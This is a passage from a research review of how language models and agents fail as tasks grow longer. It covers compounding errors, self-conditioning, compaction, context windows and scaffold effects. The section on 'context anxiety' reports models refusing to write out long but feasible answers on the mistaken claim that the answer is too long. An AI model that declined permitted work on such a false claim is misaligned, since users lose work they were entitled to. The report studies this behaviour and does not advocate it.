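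However, some models in that study went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with 10, although both solutions start with the same moves. A constant error rate does not explain this difference. We would expect it if the models worked less carefully on problems that need longer answers.

Agents can test their work, so the assumption that one mistake ruins the whole task often doesn't hold for them. If a model gets 1 percent of its steps wrong but finds and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then 693 steps instead of 69. Being able to test its work helps explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild a large program in Epoch AI's benchmark.

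### A task with nothing to work out

Sinha and colleagues tested the other assumption, that step accuracy stays constant. They gave each model both the method and all the facts, so that it could fail only by carrying out the steps badly. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

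The researchers tested open models of different sizes from two families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99 percent would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

When tested separately, the models could easily look up a number or add two numbers, even over many turns. They found it somewhat harder to keep a running total of numbers given directly in the prompt, and harder still when they also had to look the numbers up. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty is keeping track of the total while doing something else.

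Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, although nearly all of them started with almost perfect accuracy. These models would have scored about the same on a test of single steps.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not by itself make later turns incorrect. The decline could be due to the growing length of the transcript, the mistakes in it, or both.

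To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones. They varied the share that were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100. The transcript was equally long in every condition, so any difference between conditions had to come from the errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, many models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

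Model size helped with the first problem but not the second. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but also got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers suggest that the models are continuing a pattern, because they are trained to predict likely text and a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

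Under this measure, a model that corrected an old mistake in the total would lose the point for that turn, because its answer would not follow from its previous one. This penalty probably explains little of the decline, since a model answering without reasoning could hardly recalculate a sum of 100 numbers.

Self-conditioning is harder to demonstrate in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that a similar process was at work in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). In these cases the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, but it may have done so simply because it did not know what else to do.

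### What reasoning changes

With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning models receive extra training that rewards correct results, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. If the second explanation matters more, models that keep their old reasoning in the transcript, as recent Claude models do, may be less protected from the effect.

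Other remedies helped less. When the researchers told models to check their previous total before each turn, Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checking itself. Taking a majority vote among several quick answers helped only slightly, even when the answers together used as many tokens as reasoning would have. Showing the model only its most recent turns did help, but this works because the latest total contains everything the model needs to continue, and the recent turns of an agent's transcript rarely do.

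Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single response. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the largest number of words it could add up correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six words.

| Model, with reasoning | Steps in one response at 80% success | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
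| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The error rates follow from the compounding rule and are only a rough guide, because a model that sees all the numbers at once can add them in any order and check the result. To rule out such shortcuts, the researchers also had models multiply a chain of small matrices, where the order matters, and reasoning again made a large difference. All these models date from 2025, so the lengths don't show what the leading models can do now. The gap between GPT-5 and the rest is still informative, because models with fairly similar scores on many short tests differed here by a factor of 5 to 18.

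### A formula for the error rate

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, trace errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next one. In a long list of similar tokens, a little of this weight goes to the wrong ones. The resulting disturbances add up, and the model outputs a wrong token once their sum passes a threshold. Because the same flaw affects every step, the errors are not independent, and Raju and Netrapalli argue that treating each output token as a separate chance of error fits the data poorly.

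From this they derive a formula for a, the probability that the whole output is correct, on a task of length c. They write it with the incomplete gamma function, but it is equivalent to

a = P(X < q / (r × c²)),

where X is the sum of the squares of q independent random numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The parameter r measures how noisy the model is on this task, and q is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

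The formula and the compounding rule predict different curves. In one experiment, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They scrambled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied an exact rule for every move. With their fitted values for Gemini 2.5 Pro (r = 0.000075, q = 3), the formula predicts 50 percent accuracy at about 130 moves. The table compares the two curves when both pass through that point.

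| Moves requested | Constant step accuracy | Raju and Netrapalli's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 71% | 98% |
| 130 | 50% | 50% |
| 260 | 25% | 10% |
| 520 | 6% | 1% |

On their account, a model is almost perfect up to a certain length and then gets worse quickly. This looks like the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues described, but the model had the method and the answers were short, so it can't have failed because it didn't know the method or ran out of room.

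Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used about 200,000 prompts, typically 200 for each length and model, which cost around $11,000. The tasks included reversing a list, adding, multiplying and applying a chain of simple calculations. The formula fitted well in nearly all cases, with some deviations, but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model switched methods depending on how long the numbers were. When they told it which method to use, the formula fitted again. This supports their explanation, although they proposed it only after seeing the failure.

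A good fit supports the shape of the curve more than it supports the proposed mechanism. A formula with two adjustable parameters can match many curves that start flat and then fall. The formula fitted the data equally well on average with c in place of c², which would mean that the disturbances are independent. The fitted values of q also range from 0.24 to 13.9, and 0.24 is hard to interpret as a number of competing tokens.

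A change to the prompt gives better evidence that models lose track of which digit is which. If they do, labelling the digits should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each multiplication as a product of polynomials, so that each digit came with a power of x marking its place. By their fitted values, the length at which the model got half the answers right rose from about 8 digits to 17, compared with 12 for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. However, the new prompt also makes the model work through the problem differently, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

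The experiment also shows that horizon length depends on both the model and the procedure. DeepSeek-R1's 50 percent point on the scrambled Tower of Hanoi was only about 37 moves, but in the Apple study it sometimes completed all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle.

### Models that stop because the answer looks too long

Accumulated slips cannot explain why a model sometimes declines to write out the answer, as in the response that Opus and Lawsen quoted. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and called the behaviour "context anxiety", a term that the company Cognition had introduced for how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved near its token limits.

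Igbinedion and colleagues gave six reasoning models 30 Tower of Hanoi puzzles of each size from 2 to 12 disks, except 9 and 11. Each model had the largest output limit its provider offered. They used another language model to search the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. They attributed a failed run to context anxiety if it contained such a statement, and otherwise to a lack of capability.

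By their own estimates, the 12-disk puzzle exceeds the limits of the two Claude models, although they maintain that every puzzle fitted. They estimate that a move takes about 25 tokens for Claude and 13 for the others. Twelve disks need 4,095 moves, which is about 102,000 tokens for Claude.

| Model | Failures attributed to context anxiety | Accuracy with 8 disks | Tokens for a 12-disk answer | Output limit |
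|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 41% | 102,375 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 53,235 | 60,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 53,235 | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 53,235 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 102,375 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 53,235 | 65,536 |

Claude models were correct when they wrote that they had no room for the 12-disk answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had room for it, but with fewer than 7,000 tokens left for reasoning, or less than two per move. The ten-disk answer took at most 25,575 tokens, so any model that declined to write it did have enough room. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on about 86 of its 270 problems, and about 63 of those failures included a remark about length. Up to 30 of the 63 were 12-disk puzzles, but the remark also appeared in at least 33 of the other 56 failures.

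Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, the models that Shojaee and colleagues relied on most, have the highest shares, so Opus and Lawsen were probably right that some failures in the Apple study were refusals to write a long list. But giving up does not explain the differences in accuracy between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses hardly ever included complaints about length, yet it had the lowest accuracy of the six models. Such complaints were far less common in Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses than in its predecessor's, but its accuracy with eight disks was only 14 points higher.

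The small shares in the table are unreliable. Three people labelled 50 of the reasoning texts, and compared with their consensus, the automatic judging wrongly flagged 21 percent of the harmless texts and missed 20 percent of the real cases. Errors at that rate could easily produce a share of 5 or 10 percent on their own. The accuracy figures are also questionable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 2 percent with 12 disks, although one success in 30 would be 3.3 percent and the researchers estimated that a complete answer did not fit.

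### Whether a wrong estimate makes models give up

Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens the answer will take. In runs with a remark about length, the models' estimates were about 24 percent too high, and in the other runs they were 19 percent too low.

The researchers obtained these estimates by showing a model its finished solution and asking it to count the tokens, so they don't measure what length the model predicted when it stopped. An error of 24 percent is also too small to explain why it stopped. A Claude model that overestimated a ten-disk answer by that much would predict about 31,700 tokens, less than half its limit. To stop because of length, it would have to be wrong about the limit itself or treat such a long answer as impractical for another reason.

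For the same model and number of disks, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in runs where the model remarked on length. When those runs succeeded, their answers were 54 percent longer. A focus on length may lower accuracy, but a model may also start commenting on length because it is already having difficulty with the task.

There is no dispute about room in a second task, which was to find the shortest path through a grid of up to 12 by 12 squares. Igbinedion and colleagues put the longest answer at about 7,000 tokens by assuming that the model draws the whole grid after every move, but the prompt asks only for a list of directions, which takes 24 short lines. The answer fits easily by either estimate, so any complaint about a lack of room was mistaken. Runs with such complaints were again less accurate, but their correct answers were shorter than those from other runs, the opposite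 of the result on the Tower of Hanoi.

Igbinedion and colleagues came closest to testing the cause with an experiment that changed a model's training. They further trained GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on reasoning that had led to correct answers and contained no remarks about length. They trained it on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested it on puzzles with odd numbers.

| Disks | Remarks about length, before and after | Puzzles solved of 30, before and after | Solved after training on all correct reasoning |
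|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% → 2% | 29 → 29 | 28 |
| 5 | 28% → 12% | 23 → 25 | 14 |
| 7 | 63% → 34% | 1 → 2 | 0 |

The training made the remarks much rarer, so developers can change the tendency to give up. With seven disks, however, the retrained model solved only one more puzzle out of 30. Instead of giving up, it wrote up to 38,000 tokens and then got the answer wrong. The training therefore exposed another weakness in this model at this puzzle size, besides its mistaken belief.

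The last column is a control: the researchers trained the same model on correct reasoning whether or not it mentioned length. With five disks, the control did much worse than the filtered version, which suggests that filtering out remarks about length mattered. On the smallest path-finding grids, however, the control solved 7 of 30, the filtered version 9 and the untrained model 1, so most of the gain there came from training on correct reasoning in general.

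### Asking for a few moves at a time

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves per request, each time continuing from where its last moves had led, it still failed from about eight disks. This rules out the output limit as the cause, since no single response had to be long. It also makes a mistaken belief about the limit unlikely, unless the model was still thinking about the length of the whole solution. They conclude that the difficulty lies in the structure of the puzzle. But splitting up the answer does not reduce the number of moves that have to be right. A model that gets each move right 99 percent of the time completes the 255 moves needed for eight disks in only 7.7 percent of attempts, whether it writes them in one response or in 50. It would then have a 45 percent chance of failing ten times in a row, so accumulated errors would also explain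 the result.

In another test, two copies of the model took turns and built on each other's moves. They did worse, and began to have trouble at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves. In most runs they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. The models either had no method or lost track of it as they responded to each other, since mistakes in applying the rules cannot explain a loop of legal moves. The result also shows that adding a second copy can lower a score, so a multi-agent system's failure is weak evidence about what one copy of the model could do.

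### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin changed the procedure so that errors no longer accumulated. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason before it answers.

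The system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes that position to the next call. No call includes the full history, so neither a long transcript nor earlier mistakes can affect it.

The software also collects several answers for each move and accepts one when it is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

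1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The model's error rate on single moves was on the order of one in 1,000. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves at that rate is less than one in 10^455. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, raises it to 99.9 percent. Voting helps this much because each additional vote required divides the error rate by about a thousand.

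This calculation assumes that errors on the same move are independent. A position that regularly confuses the model could produce several votes for the same wrong answer. The researchers found that such shared errors were more common in answers that were very long or badly formatted, so the software discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and queried the model again. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, but every move was correct.

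The result shows that GPT-4.1 mini can apply a given rule to a given position very reliably, and that its error rate per move did not increase with the number of disks. The failures of larger models on ten disks therefore do not mean that late moves are harder than early ones. The result does not show that the model could keep track of a million moves, find a strategy or divide up the task, because the software tracked the moves and the researchers supplied the strategy and the division. A user who cares only about the outcome can credit the whole system with solving the puzzle, but an evaluator should not conclude that the model can complete a million-move task on its own.

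This kind of reliability took more than 3.1 million calls, with at least three per move. At a tenth of a cent per call, the run would cost about $3,100. If each answer were 500 tokens long, the output alone would cost about $63,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's price. Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's total cost from its price and its error rate on a sample of moves. They chose GPT-4.1 mini because it was thousands of dollars cheaper overall, although some reasoning models made fewer mistakes.

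Time could be a greater obstacle. If each move took five seconds and had to wait for the one before, a run of about a million moves would last 61 days. Unlike most real tasks, the Tower of Hanoi lets an evaluator calculate every position in advance and test the moves in parallel, as Meyerson and colleagues did when they estimated error rates.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that a task should be split into the smallest possible steps, since votes on longer pieces rarely agree exactly. But by their formula, such small steps save less money when the model is accurate. At one error in 1,000 moves, asking for 100 moves per call would raise the expected cost by only about 10 percent and need far fewer calls. This assumes that the error rate stays the same within a call, but Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without reasoning get worse as they go. How finely to divide a task therefore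 depends on how quickly the model's accuracy declines, which an evaluator can measure on a sample before paying for the full run.

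## Whether the context window still limits the length of a test

The model that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi never came close to filling its context window, and Epoch AI's agents can use a billion tokens in one run with compaction. The context window therefore no longer limits the length of a run. It still limits how much text a model can consider at once, which matters more for some tasks than others.

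### Current windows

The leading American developers now offer windows of about a million tokens. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, all four current Claude models have the same window, from Fable 5.2 down to the small and cheap Haiku 5.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives the same figure for that model, and the website AI Toolbox lists the exact window size of the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory's page on OpenAI's November release, lists OpenAI's stated limits for GPT-6 Astra. Some smaller models, such as the one described in Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT*, have smaller windows.

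| Model | Context window | Output limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 (at most 922,000 of input) | 128,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | up to 1 million | 64,000 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 262,144 | 128,000 |

Claude Opus 4.1, released in 2025, has a context window of 200,000 tokens. Several of the experiments below used models with windows of about that size, so the lengths at which those models failed are out of date, though the reasons they failed are likely to stay relevant for longer.

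Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" for Gemini's million-token window. Retrieval here means finding a piece of information in a long text. A model can do this well and still be unable to count how many lines of the same text meet some condition.

### Finding one line or combining all of them

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, argue that the length of input a model can handle depends on the task, because models fail at harder tasks on shorter inputs. They compared three tasks in which the amount of work grows at different rates as the input gets longer. The counts in the table are for hypothetical inputs of 1,000 and 2,000 lines.

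| Task | What the answer depends on | Work in 1,000 lines | Work in 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | One phrase or number hidden in unrelated text | 1 line | 1 line |
| OOLONG | Nearly every line, which the model has to classify | 1,000 lines | 2,000 lines |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of lines | 499,500 pairs | 1,999,000 pairs |

The researchers gave GPT-5 inputs of about 8,000 to one million tokens, though it accepts at most 272,000. Within that limit, it kept finding the hidden phrase as the text grew, but its accuracy fell on OOLONG and fell at shorter lengths on OOLONG-Pairs. It scored 44 percent on OOLONG with 131,000 tokens of input, less than half its limit, and 0.1 percent on OOLONG-Pairs with 32,000.

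The second score probably reflects a problem with writing as well as reading. The answer to a question about pairs is a list of every qualifying pair, which can be very long, and Zhang and colleagues note that a model has to assemble it from parts. The OOLONG result is easier to interpret because the many classifications lead to one final answer.

Zhang and colleagues then changed how the model gets the input. Their method, the recursive language model, stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only the length of the text, its opening words and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that searches or splits the text and calls a second model on each piece, for example to classify every line. The session stores the results, and only a short excerpt of what the code prints enters the main model's transcript. GPT-5 was the main model, and the cheaper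 GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

The table compares this with putting the whole input in the prompt. It also includes BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that come with 1,000 documents, of which only a few matter. Average costs per question are in brackets.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 0%, too long | 44% ($0.14) | 0.1% ($0.16) |
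| Recursive language model | 91% ($0.99) | 56% ($0.43) | 58% ($0.33) |

The documents in BrowseComp-Plus were more than 20 times as long as GPT-5's maximum input, but the method got around this limit. The input for the other two tasks fitted easily, and GPT-5 still did much better when it worked through the text in pieces. Working this way usually cost more, and the cost was harder to predict. On OOLONG the standard deviation of the cost was $0.85, twice the average, because GPT-5 had difficulty on some runs and made many extra calls. A tight cost limit would cut those runs off.

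### Many items or a long text

A longer input usually contains more to process, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or from the extra work. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados separated these two causes in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (March 2026). They gave 16 models eight simple tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a set of film reviews or adding up the answers to arithmetic problems. They put between 2 and 2,000 items in each prompt, using only items that every model had answered correctly when given them one at a time.

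Accuracy fell slowly up to about 100 items and then much faster. With 1,000 items, no model gave the right total more than 40 percent of the time, and with 2,000, every model was right less than 20 percent of the time.

To test the effect of length, the researchers added a block of irrelevant sentences to each item, which increased the average item from 136 to 326 tokens. For a given number of items, the success rate hardly changed. In a further analysis that included sets of unusually long and unusually short items, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length was close to zero.

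This padding was easy to ignore because it repeated the same few sentences and a label marked it as irrelevant. The experiment shows that text requiring no work does little harm at these lengths, but real collections of documents contain passages that look relevant but are not.

Much of the collapse would also occur if models were no worse at handling long prompts. The total had to be exactly right, so small error rates add up as the number of items grows. A model that classifies each item correctly 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets all 200 items right in 82 percent of attempts, all 1,000 in 37 percent and all 2,000 in 14 percent. Chen and colleagues also limited each response to 20,000 tokens, which leaves ten tokens per item when there are 2,000. When models had to list their answer for every item, almost 30 percent of responses at that size were too garbled or incomplete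 for the software to read. The token limit may have caused some of those failures.

Models rarely warned that a job was too big. In 171 of 4,620 experiments, models answered for only some of the items, and they suggested splitting the job into batches in only 27 of those.

### Agents that gather their own context

Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent decides what to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) tests how agents perform as the amount of material they have to search grows. In one task, the agent has to find all of a student's final exams on a course website and in emails, and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same while the researchers add courses, announcements and messages.

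The size of this environment is the number of tokens in everything an agent would need to read, and it ranges from 8,000 to 256,000. At each size, each model attempted 15 tasks in five random versions, for a total of 75 runs. A run succeeds only if the final state of the files and databases is correct. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
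|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96% | 84% | 65% | 45% | 34% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72% | 60% | 52% | 44% | 39% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64% | 40% | 36% | 32% | 21% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 79% | 61% | 45% | 16% | 11% | 7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 75% | 39% | 25% | 13% | 8% | 3% |

When a transcript exceeded a model's context window, the scaffold deleted the oldest text and kept the most recent. Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 often had to repeat tool calls to recover the deleted information. In environments of 128,000 tokens, Opus 4.5's transcripts averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window. GPT-5.2's averaged 141,000 and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 101,000, so both models usually still had their whole transcript.

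The differences between models' scores therefore partly reflect the sizes of their context windows. Opus 4.5 was 24 points ahead of GPT-5.2 in the smallest environments and about level at 96,000 tokens. Beyond that, GPT-5.2 led by only three to five runs out of 75, which could be chance, but chance does not explain the loss of a 24-point lead. We cannot tell from these results how much of that lead Opus 4.5 would have kept with a larger window. An evaluator could find out by giving all models the same window, or by reporting the runs without deletions separately.

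Deletions do not explain the whole decline. Gemini 3 Flash's window was ten times as long as its average transcript, yet its accuracy fell from 64 to 21 percent. The agents made mistakes that a larger window does not fix. Zeng and colleagues found that they stopped exploring too soon. The number of tool calls rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens and then levelled off. In one run, the agent fetched the first 100 products in a shop that had over 200, found none that met the conditions and finished. Other agents ignored the emails, renamed columns they had been told to keep, or read a measurement correctly as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

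### The case that short contexts are enough

If models use long contexts poorly, it may be better to avoid them. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues conclude in *You don't need long context* (November 2026) that neither long tasks nor long documents require a long context. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a window of 1.05 million tokens.

On six benchmarks of long tasks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, researchers compared agents that kept their full history with agents that compacted it. In most of these tests, they limited the context to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens, and compaction began at about three-quarters of the limit. Across 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, compaction changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between −3.3 and +4.4. When the scaffold compacted after every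 action, Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 70.0 percent with its full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 82.4 percent, compared with 84.4 percent.

These results show that frequent compaction does little harm to two strong models on these benchmarks, but they are little evidence about tasks that would fill a large window, because few of the runs were long. With the full history, the median transcript was between 7,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and benchmark. With the 48,000-token limit, the median number of compactions was zero, so at least half of the runs still kept their full history.

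Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction could cut the cost of the long tasks by a factor of 2.2 to 8.8 if providers charged less for short contexts. The estimate assumes that a token costs a fifth as much with a 16,000-token window as with the full one, a ratio based on the speed of three open-weight models on rented hardware. At list prices, compaction raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 Sol in 21 of the 22 settings. The table shows why for SWE-bench Verified with a 16,000-token limit.

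| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full history | Compaction | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 100.2 million tokens | 45.8 million | −$21.76 |
| New input | 16.4 million | 19.7 million | +$13.20 |
| Output | 3.1 million | 5.3 million | +$44.00 |
| Total cost | $167.68 | $203.12 | +$35.44 |

Compaction reduced rereading, which is cheap, but added writing, which is expensive. These runs were too short for it to save money overall. Compaction pays off in runs of hundreds of turns, where rereading is a much larger share of the bill. Opus 4.5 reread about four times as much text on the same benchmark, and compaction cut its bill from $420 to $313.

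On seven long-document benchmarks, the researchers left the text in files and let the agent search them and read short passages. AA-LCR offers the cleanest comparison because its 100 questions are about sets of documents averaging 100,000 tokens, so the whole input fits in either model's window. Opus 4.5 answered 65 percent correctly with the documents in the prompt and 84 percent when it searched them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 82 to 83 percent. Searching also reduced the cost at list prices, from $52 to $26.50 for Opus 4.5 and from $37.60 to $11.60 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

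Some of the larger gains are less convincing, because the models apparently never received the full text in the comparison runs, which had no file search. BABILong has 550 questions with inputs of 64,000 to one million tokens. If each of the five lengths is double the previous one and has the same number of questions, the inputs total about 216 million tokens, but the comparison runs used only about 70 million. The gains of 23 and 25 points on that benchmark may be partly due to truncation, since a model cannot answer a question about a passage that the software cut off.

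Searching also works well on the benchmarks because most answers depend on a small part of the text. Belcak and colleagues found that agents read about the same amount however long the document was. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 in Claude Code, once with the input in the prompt and once with it in a file. Using a file raised the score from 0 to 84 percent on BrowseComp-Plus, where a few documents contain the answer. The score rose only from 40 to 48 percent on OOLONG and from 0.1 to 6.5 percent on OOLONG-Pairs, where answers depend on every line. Searching does not help much on such tasks, so the agent needs a way to process the text piece by piece, such as code that can call a model on each line.

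### What compaction loses

Belcak and colleagues describe a task on which compaction must eventually fail. An agent uses a tool to toss a coin repeatedly and later has to report the result of one particular toss. A summary of fixed length cannot hold an unlimited number of results, so at some point the agent no longer has the answer. If the agent only had to report the number of heads, a running total would be enough. Whether compaction loses important information therefore depends on whether anyone can tell in advance which details the agent will need.

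As a remedy, they suggest that the scaffold keep the full transcript in a file that the agent can search. This works as long as the agent realises that something is missing from its context and knows what to look for.

Zhang and colleagues argue that compaction fails on tasks like OOLONG because it depends on early details being safe to forget. The argument makes sense, but their own OOLONG scores do not test it well. An agent with compaction scored 46 percent on OOLONG and 0.1 percent on OOLONG-Pairs. Both inputs fitted in GPT-5's window, and the runs cost about the same as those without compaction, so the agent probably had little need to summarise. On BrowseComp-Plus, where it did need to summarise, it scored 70.5 percent, about 21 points below the recursive method. Part of that gap may be because Zhang and colleagues saved money by using GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, to write the summaries.

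The content of the summary also affects results. Belcak and colleagues got better results from summaries that briefed the agent on the remaining work than from faithful accounts of what had happened. Their summaries contain a nearly exact copy of the task, the agent's current plan, and the conditions for considering the task complete. Another evaluator who compacts at the same point but with different instructions may therefore get a different score.

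### Scores for a model and its scaffold together

Models also differ in how well they tolerate compaction. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that four open-weight models solved in the experiments by Belcak and colleagues.

| Model | Full history | Limit of 48,000 | Limit of 32,000 | Limit of 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 72.6% | 73.0% | 73.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 68.6% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 65.0% |
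| Step 3.7 Flash | 70.0% | 66.8% | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 53.0% | 49.2% | 40.4% | 3.6% |

Step 3.7 Flash scores slightly higher than Qwen 3.6 27B with the full history but 8 points lower at the tightest limit. Qwen 3 Coder Next wrote such long transcripts that it had little room to make progress between compactions. Its score of 3.6 percent is mostly a result of the tightest limit, since it solved half of the tasks without that limit. On Terminal-Bench, the same limit made almost no difference to its score.

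LOCA-bench shows an equally wide range for one model. In environments of 128,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 scored as follows.

| Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Agent, Anthropic's general framework for agents | 26.7% |
| Basic scaffold | 34.0% |
| Basic scaffold with the researchers' programmatic tool calling | 40.0% |
| Basic scaffold with Anthropic's programmatic tool calling | 49.3% |

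With programmatic tool calling, the model writes code that calls the tools and returns only the final result. The code can go through every page of a product list, so the agent is less likely to stop after the first 100 items, and the pages never enter the transcript. In Claude Agent, the model started helper agents without giving them the tools they needed, and had to redo the work itself.

When Zeng and colleagues told models after each tool call how much of the context window was left, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21 to 33 percent, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 11 to 4 percent. Compaction let DeepSeek-V3.2 keep working far past its window, but its transcripts grew from 191,000 to almost 1.5 million tokens and it solved only two more of the 75 tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, compaction changed the score by less than three points. The scaffold compacted their transcripts only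 at 200,000 tokens, and their average run was much shorter.

A company that plans to use a model in its own scaffold cannot assume it will get the published score. To compare models, an evaluator can use the same scaffold for all of them, which is fair in one sense but may suit some models better than others. The evaluator can also give each model the scaffold that suits it best and compare the pairs of model and scaffold.

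### What a test report has to state

A test report should state the context window the model had in the test, because it can differ from the advertised one. Anthropic's developer page *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens, but Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 500,000 for the same model in the chat product. The maximum input can also be smaller than the window. Blackbox AI's *GPT-5.2 context limits* gives a maximum input of 272,000 tokens, so a 300,000-token prompt returns an error even though the window is 400,000 tokens.

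If the software shortens inputs or transcripts that are too long, readers need to know which part it removes. Deleting the oldest text can remove the task's instructions unless the scaffold keeps them, and cutting off the end of a document can remove the answer. The report should also state how many runs were shortened at each problem size, so that readers can see where a drop in accuracy coincides with missing text.

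A report of test results should give the number of tokens that triggers compaction, the model that writes the summary, the summary's instructions and maximum length, and whether the agent can still search the old transcript. It should also give the number of compactions per run, because if the median is zero, the score shows very little about how the model works with compaction.

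## Whether results on short instances hold for long ones

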